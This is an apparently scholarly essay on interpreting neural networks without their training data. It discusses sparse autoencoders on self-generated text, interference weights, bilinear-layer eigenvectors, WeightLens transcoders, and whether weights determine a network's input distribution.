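The analyst would miss it 82% of the time. They would need about 3 million sequences, or 1.5 billion tokens, to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and one appearance would not be enough for an autoencoder to learn a feature for it.

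A random sample of the real pretraining data would miss the same content just as often. But an analyst who has the full dataset can search it for a rare subject instead of relying on a sample. Real data also contain rare subjects at the correct frequency, whereas a model may write about them too seldom with almost no effect on its loss. If the model wrote this content a tenth as often as it occurred in training, a sample of the same size would miss it 98% of the time. Prompting the model for the subject would help, but the analyst would first have to think of it.

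### Training a model on its own text

If self-generated text were equivalent to pretraining data, continuing a model's training on either should give similar results. Gupte and colleagues tested this with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In each of five generations, they sampled about 5 million tokens from the latest version of the model and trained that version on the sample. They trained a control copy on the same amount of fresh text from the Pile. By the fifth generation, the self-trained Pythia's perplexity on unseen Pile text was 2.13 times that of its control, and the self-trained Gemma's was 1.46 times that of its control.

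These ratios overstate how poor the first samples were. When x is drawn from the model itself, the average gradient of log p(x) is

Σ_x p(x) ∇log p(x) = Σ_x ∇p(x) = ∇1 = 0

so self-generated text gives the model no reason to change in any particular direction. Any finite sample still shifts the weights at random, and nothing in the next generation's text corrects the shift, because the altered model wrote it. Real text keeps pulling the control back. A model that began as a perfect copy of the training distribution would therefore also drift away over several generations. Gemma's ratio has a further problem, since its control improved as it trained on more of the collection used in the test.

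Gupte and colleagues mainly asked whether a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model would still work on the later ones. It became steadily worse at reconstructing activations. In Gemma, reconstruction worsened slightly in an early layer and greatly in a late one. Training the autoencoder further on each new model removed most of the reconstruction error.

In Pythia, the individual features did not recover as well. Classifiers that used only the one, two or five most relevant features remained less accurate than in the control, while those that used all the features were about as accurate. The information was still there but spread across more features. The results for Gemma were mixed.

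For example, suppose feature z₁ is high on text about sport and z₂ varies for unrelated reasons. Replace them with (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2, and rotate their directions to match. The rebuilt activations stay the same, and a classifier that uses both new features can still recover z₁, but neither new feature identifies sport by itself. The probes in *FaithfulSAE* also used rebuilt activations, so they could not have detected this kind of damage. An analyst who trains on self-generated text should also test individual features.

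### Which text should the analyst use?

Supporters of self-generated text can argue that matching the pretraining data is not the ideal. The training data may include a web page in a language the model barely learned, but activations on that page reveal little about the mechanisms the model has. The model's own samples contain what it learned well enough to reproduce, in roughly the proportions it learned. Williams and colleagues add that individual training documents can be noisy and unrepresentative.

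The weakness of this argument is that a model in use mostly reads text that people wrote, and it may respond in important ways to inputs it would almost never produce. For example, chat models refuse many harmful requests, and researchers can find a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones.

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could represent the refusal direction. They trained two autoencoders on activations from Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a small chat model, using 400 million tokens of the Pile for one and 400 million tokens from a million real chat conversations for the other. On chat text, the chat-trained autoencoder did modestly better by the usual measure, explaining 81% of the variance in the activations, compared with 75% for the Pile-trained one. But a single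 feature of the chat-trained autoencoder approximated the refusal direction about as well as 32 features of the Pile-trained one.

They suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an autoencoder to use one of its 32,768 features to represent them. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder trained on chat conversations using the model before chat training represented the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile using the chat model. These results come from one small model and one autoencoder per condition. If they hold more widely, text sampled from the start token would probably have the same gap as the Pile, since a pretrained model imitating web text would rarely produce harmful requests addressed to a chatbot.

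Combining outside inputs with the model's own replies may work better than using either alone. In *Think Before You Prune*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) removed half the weights of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. They calibrated the pruning with web and encyclopedia text, with maths problems and their published solutions, or with the same problems and the model's own reasoning. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the pruned model scored 35.1% when calibrated with its own reasoning, 24.4% with the published solutions, and about 26.6% at best with web and encyclopedia text.

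The advantage disappeared when they deleted the chain of thought and kept only the final answers. Reasoning that led to wrong answers was almost as useful as reasoning that led to right ones, averaging 40.6% on three hard tests compared with 41.3%. Apparently the text helped because it showed the model working as it normally does. The model could generate that text itself, but the problems came from real datasets, and an analyst without any would have to guess what people ask.

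## Does recoverable data make interpretation without data possible?

When the training data are missing, an analyst can still get inputs from the network itself, either by inverting it or by having it generate text. If those inputs are good enough, the analyst could interpret the network without a dataset. Whether this counts as interpretation "without data" depends on which of three conditions the phrase refers to.

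- **No dataset.** The analyst receives only the network, but may run any inputs they can produce. Data-free distillation and quantization take their name from this condition.
- **No inputs.** The analyst studies the numbers in the file and never runs the network.
- **No assumptions about inputs.** The findings are distribution-free, meaning that they hold for every possible input, likely or not.

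A method can meet one condition and fail another. Inverting an image classifier with a smoothness penalty requires no dataset, but it involves running thousands of inputs through the network and assuming that smooth images are likely. Nagel and colleagues' formula for the average activation can be computed without running any inputs, but it assumes that activations follow a normal distribution. If a network has only ten on–off inputs, an analyst could run all 1,024 combinations without assuming which are likely.

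### The argument

The case for interpreting a network from its weights and the data recovered from them has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Which mechanisms a network has depends on which activations occur in it.
2. The network determines the distribution of those activations well enough.
3. So the network alone is enough to find its mechanisms.

Premise 1 implies that interpretation needs data, and premise 2 is that the network can supply it. Refuting premise 1 would not defeat the conclusion, because if mechanisms did not depend on activations, the analyst could read them straight from the weights without data. The conclusion could fail only if premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false.

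### Large weights that explain nothing

Some of the best evidence for premise 1 comes from connections that look important in the weights but are useless on real text. They arise because the parts of a transformer communicate through a shared vector, the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than there are things to represent.

Suppose a network has three tokens and should connect each one only to its own output. In three dimensions, the tokens' vectors can be perpendicular, so the unwanted connections are zero. In two dimensions, the most even arrangement puts the vectors 120° apart. Each token then has a connection of 1 to its own output and −0.5 to each of the other two. The −0.5 connections are only a side effect of having too few dimensions.

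Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study such side effects in a one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They define interference weights as connections between interpretable components through the residual stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Some connect components that are never active together on real data, but the definition also covers connections that make predictions worse.

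Turner and colleagues rewrote the model's 2.9 million parameters as 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts the token "E" after "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. An analyst who ranked the connections from "IN" by size would put this one first.

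To find out which connections matter, Turner and colleagues estimated how much the model's output probabilities would change without each one. For a connection of size w to output token j, this "effectiveness" is

½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation at the connection's source, p_j is the probability the model gives to token j, and E averages over text. Suppose the source is active, with s = 1, on 1% of tokens. A connection of size 2 to an output with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 0.0032. A connection of size 4 to an output with a probability of 0.001% has an effectiveness of 0.0000008, which is 4,000 times smaller even though the connection is twice as large.

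The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked connections by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second. Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, whereas removing the smallest connections raised it much more. Computing the effectiveness scores used about 537 million tokens of the training corpus.

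In another case, a feature responds to line breaks, mostly in computer code. Its largest positive incoming connections are from positions in the text, which suggests that it responds to a token's position. But position also reaches the feature through the attention layer, and on real text the two contributions almost cancel.

Large weights do not always mislead. For a feature that detects Chinese text, the largest connections raise the probability of the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these connections help the model. But an analyst can't tell from a weight's size alone whether it is misleading.

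One could object that the connection from "IN" to "utions" is real and acts every time "IN" appears. Turner and colleagues accept that large connections reflect a real part of the computation. But a list of every contribution, however slight, doesn't explain much, and even after they removed 70% of the connections, about 99 million remained.

### Definitions of a mechanism that include the data

Some researchers define a mechanism partly by its dependence on data. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's parameters into components that add up to the originals. Each component should be simple, and as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one training input. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, for example, deleting it should change the output only on inputs that use this fact.

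The best decomposition can therefore change with the inputs, even if the parameters stay the same. If two facts always came up together, putting both in one component would reduce the number needed for each input. Braun and colleagues tested their method on three toy networks with known mechanisms, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends this family of methods to a language model.

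*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) interprets single weights by describing the inputs on which deleting the weight changes the model's predictions. One weight matters on the words "import" and "from" in a model trained on Python code, with about 99% of its weights forced to zero during training. The descriptions held up reliably on new text for 15% of this model's nonzero weights, but for only 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model.

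### Reading weights without running the network

Premise 1 is weaker for networks designed to be easier to read. The output of a ReLU neuron such as ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is either x₁ + x₂ or zero, depending on the input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers that instead multiply two linear functions of the input. For example,

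(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

which is true for every input. More generally, any output of a bilinear layer without constant terms can be written as

Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)²

where the v_i are perpendicular directions of length 1 (eigenvectors) and each λ_i is a number (an eigenvalue). An analyst can calculate both from the weights. Each term measures how strongly the input lines up with one direction, and the terms do not interact.

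Pearce and colleagues tried this on a published puzzle, in which a classifier labels handwritten digits by a secret rule. The label is "true" if the image closely resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Earlier solvers had used the original dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest close to zero. The eigenvector for that eigenvalue, displayed as an image, showed the secret picture of the 1.

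Here the analyst needed no dataset and ran no inputs. By reading the weights, the analyst also learned something about how the labels were made, so the interpretation came first and the information about the data followed from it. Pearce and colleagues note that someone could misuse their technique to leak details of a dataset.

However, ranking eigenvectors by the size of their eigenvalues assumes that inputs vary equally in every direction, which photographs and digits don't. An eigenvector's average contribution is its eigenvalue λ times the average of (v · x)². Suppose one eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 5 but consists of corner pixels that are nearly always black, so the average of (v · x)² is 0.001. Another has an eigenvalue of 1 and an average of 0.4. The first contributes 0.005 on average and the second 0.4, so ranking by eigenvalue puts them in the wrong order for these images.

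In digit classifiers trained without added noise, some top eigenvectors concentrated on outlying pixels. These pixels were of little use for understanding how the networks classified normal digits, but Pearce and colleagues used them to build patterns that made the networks misclassify digits. The patterns changed only pixels near the edge that were active in fewer than 1% of images. An analyst who looked only at activations on normal digits could easily have missed this weakness.

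Deeper models are harder to interpret from their weights alone. Each bilinear layer doubles the polynomial degree of its input, so ten in a row compute a polynomial of degree 1,024, which nobody could read. For deeper models, Pearce and colleagues therefore started from features found by sparse autoencoders. These features came from running text through the model, so, as the researchers acknowledge, they depend on a dataset. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, the researchers used the weights to see how the features combined, and found a circuit that makes words such as "good" more likely when a negation such as "not" occurs with features for negative sentiment.

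### WeightLens and its transcoders

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, apply weight reading to ordinary language models. Their method, WeightLens, describes the features of a transcoder, a second model that imitates one layer of a transformer using a long list of features, most of them zero on any given token. The influence of an earlier feature on a later one is

(earlier feature's activation) × (d · e)

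where d is the direction that the earlier feature writes to and e is the direction that the later one reads from. The activation depends on the input, but d · e depends only on the transcoder's weights.

For each feature, WeightLens first looks for tokens whose vectors match e unusually well. It then adds the tokens that describe strongly connected earlier features. Finally, it runs each candidate token alone through the model and keeps those that activate the feature.

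That last step is necessary because the weights can be misleading. One feature in Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "all", but the tokens that best match its reading direction include "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. The feature gets much of its input from an earlier feature that also detects "all", and WeightLens can find this connection.

WeightLens produced descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. On Gemma, these descriptions were generally clearer than ones based on each feature's strongest activations, but they covered less of what the feature responds to. Many of the remaining features depend on context, so no single token activates them reliably. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that much of a transformer's behaviour can't be interpreted from weights alone, and their companion method for context-dependent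 features uses a dataset.

WeightLens depends on data even where it succeeds, because it uses transcoders that other researchers have already trained. Training a transcoder requires running inputs through the model and recording the activations. Turner and colleagues trained theirs on about 1.6 billion activation vectors from their model's training corpus. Like saved batch-normalization statistics, a transcoder is a file of numbers that summarizes activations on real inputs. An analyst could avoid using real inputs by training a transcoder on text generated by the model itself, as *FaithfulSAE* did with sparse autoencoders.

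### A network that never had training data

Not every network has a training distribution. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a transformer. Imagine a much smaller hand-written network,

f(a, b) = ReLU(a + b − 1)

whose author intended a and b to be 0 or 1. The output is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the network computes "a and b".

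This network has a mechanism but no training data, so premise 1 can't be about training data in particular. It also shows that inputs found by inversion need not have been recovered from anything. A search for an output of 1 might equally return (1, 1), (2, 0) or (0.5, 1.5), none of which is a record of past examples.

The description "a and b" is correct only for the intended inputs. If a can be 2, the output is 1 even when b is 0. The formula ReLU(a + b − 1) is a complete description that holds for all inputs, and it works well for a network with two inputs. But for a network with billions of parameters, the equivalent formula is the list of parameters. Braun and colleagues similarly point out that describing a network neuron by neuron is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long.

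Premise 1 therefore needs a small change. A network computes the same function whatever its inputs are, but whether a short description of that function is accurate depends on the inputs. Those inputs may come from a training set, a programmer's intention or the setting where people use the network.

### How accurate the inputs must be

Taken literally, premise 2 is false for many networks, because different training sets can produce the same weights and a classifier's predictions do not determine how likely its inputs are. But the premise is qualified by "well enough", and the accuracy needed depends on the question.

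| Question | What the inputs must get right |
|---|---|
| How large do a layer's activations get? | Their approximate range |
| Which eigenvectors of a bilinear layer contribute most on average? | Second moments |
| Does a neuron that needs three features at once ever fire? | Which combinations occur |
| Does a connection improve or worsen predictions? | The true next token or label |
| How does the network respond to a rare trigger? | At least one input containing the trigger |

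Rough statistics are enough to answer the first two questions. The average of (v · x)² equals vᵀMv, where M is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, so an analyst with M could correct the ranking of eigenvectors without seeing any images.

The same statistics can fail completely on the third question. Take a neuron ReLU(a + b + c − 2) that fires only when three on–off features are all on. In each of these three datasets, the listed combinations are equally common:

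| Combinations of a, b and c that occur | How often the neuron fires |
|---|---|
| All eight | 12.5% |
| 100, 010, 001 and 111 | 25% |
| 000, 110, 101 and 011 | 0% |

In all three datasets, each feature is on half the time and each pair is on together a quarter of the time. The means and covariances are therefore identical, but the neuron is useful in two datasets and dead in the third. An analyst using synthesized inputs that match only those statistics could describe a mechanism that never operates on real data.

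The fourth question is a problem even for a perfect sample of a language model's own text. Turner and colleagues measured a connection's helpfulness, which is the average rise in loss after removing it. Harmful connections have negative helpfulness. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token and p′ its probabilities after the removal. If the next token t comes from the model itself, the average rise in loss is

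Σ_t p(t) log(p(t)/p′(t)) = KL(p, p′)

which is never negative. On self-generated text, every connection would therefore seem helpful or neutral. In a sample of 7,765 connections tested on real text, the harmful ones did about 8% as much total harm as the helpful ones did good. Self-generated text would hide all of that harm. Effectiveness doesn't have this problem, because its formula uses the model's own probabilities and needs only suitable contexts.

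The same limitation applies to image inversion, because finding a network's mistakes requires some standard from outside the network. If an analyst labels a synthesized image "cat" because the classifier does, the analyst can't use the image to discover that the classifier is wrong about cats.

An analyst can sometimes use the network's loss to check substitute data. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not have the training data for the Python model, so they used a public collection of code. The model's loss was 2.34 on this collection, 3.70 on children's stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia, which suggests the code was a reasonable choice. The test is rough because repetitive text can also have a low loss. The analyst also still has to find the substitute data.

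### One network in two clinics

Even perfect recovery of the training distribution may not give the analyst the right inputs. Suppose two clinics use identical copies of a network that examines photographs of moles. Its score is

s + 2r

where s measures how irregular the mole's edge is, from 0 to 1, and r is 1 if the photograph includes a ruler and 0 otherwise. The network flags any mole with a score above 0.5.

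The first clinic never uses rulers, so the network's results there depend only on the shape of the mole. At the second clinic, doctors place a ruler beside every mole they find suspicious, and all the other moles have smooth edges (s below 0.5). There, the network flags exactly the photographs with rulers.

Any method that uses only the weights must give the same answer for both copies. "The network detects irregular edges" is an accurate summary of its decisions at the first clinic and a dangerous one at the second. The formula s + 2r is correct at both, so we can learn from the weights how the network would respond to a ruler, but not whether the doctors use one.

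Real networks contain too many such conditional facts for an analyst to examine them all, and the analyst needs to know something about the clinic to choose which to investigate. Descriptions based on one population may also fail on another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested their descriptions on new text from the same distribution and left open whether the descriptions would hold for text from a different one.

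### Which inputs should count?

The case for inversion is strongest when the analyst wants examples that activate a mechanism and does not need a faithful sample of the training data. A smoothness penalty applies equally to cats, tumours and galaxies, so whatever makes a synthesized image look like a cat must come from the network. On this view, inversion makes weight-only interpretation possible because a trained network and a weak prior such as this together supply enough inputs.

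Synthesized inputs can activate a network differently from real ones, and an analyst without data can't easily tell when this happens. To check, they could repeat the search with several unrelated priors. A mechanism that appears with all of them is more credible than one that appears with only one, which is probably an artifact of that prior. However, the priors might all share the same fault.

A sceptic can argue that inversion still uses data indirectly, because it usually relies on saved statistics, on penalties that researchers designed by studying photographs, or at least on the knowledge that photographs are smooth.

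This is a good objection to any claim that inversion is distribution-free, but it is weaker if the analyst merely lacks the dataset. A hospital that can't share its scans can still tell an outside analyst what scans look like in general, which may be enough for a search. Inversion also doesn't always bring data back, since the hand-written network had no training data.

Cho and colleagues argue in *FaithfulSAE* for a third choice, the network's own distribution. The best reason to prefer it is that interpretation is meant to explain the model. This works for language models but not for ordinary classifiers, which don't generate inputs. Even for language models, the text a model generates hides its mistakes.

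To predict what a network will do in use, we need to consider the inputs it will receive there. Neither the training data nor the model's own samples have special status for this purpose. The example of the two clinics shows that the weights need not contain the distribution of inputs in use, no matter how much they reveal about the training data. This is the most serious problem for premise 2, because better inversion can't solve it.

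But deployment data may not exist before release, and past inputs are a poor guide to what an attacker will try. Pearce and colleagues argue that methods based on a dataset may perform poorly on unfamiliar inputs, and that reading weights could offer better safety guarantees. An analyst might prove a limit on how much the unexplained part of a model can affect its output. Suppose the unexplained eigenvalues in a bilinear layer are all between −0.01 and 0.01, and no input vector is longer than 10. The unexplained part can then change the output by at most 0.01 × 10² = 1. This calculation requires no data, only a maximum input length. In a deep network, however, the uncertainty from each layer would feed into the next, and the resulting limit could easily be too loose to be useful.
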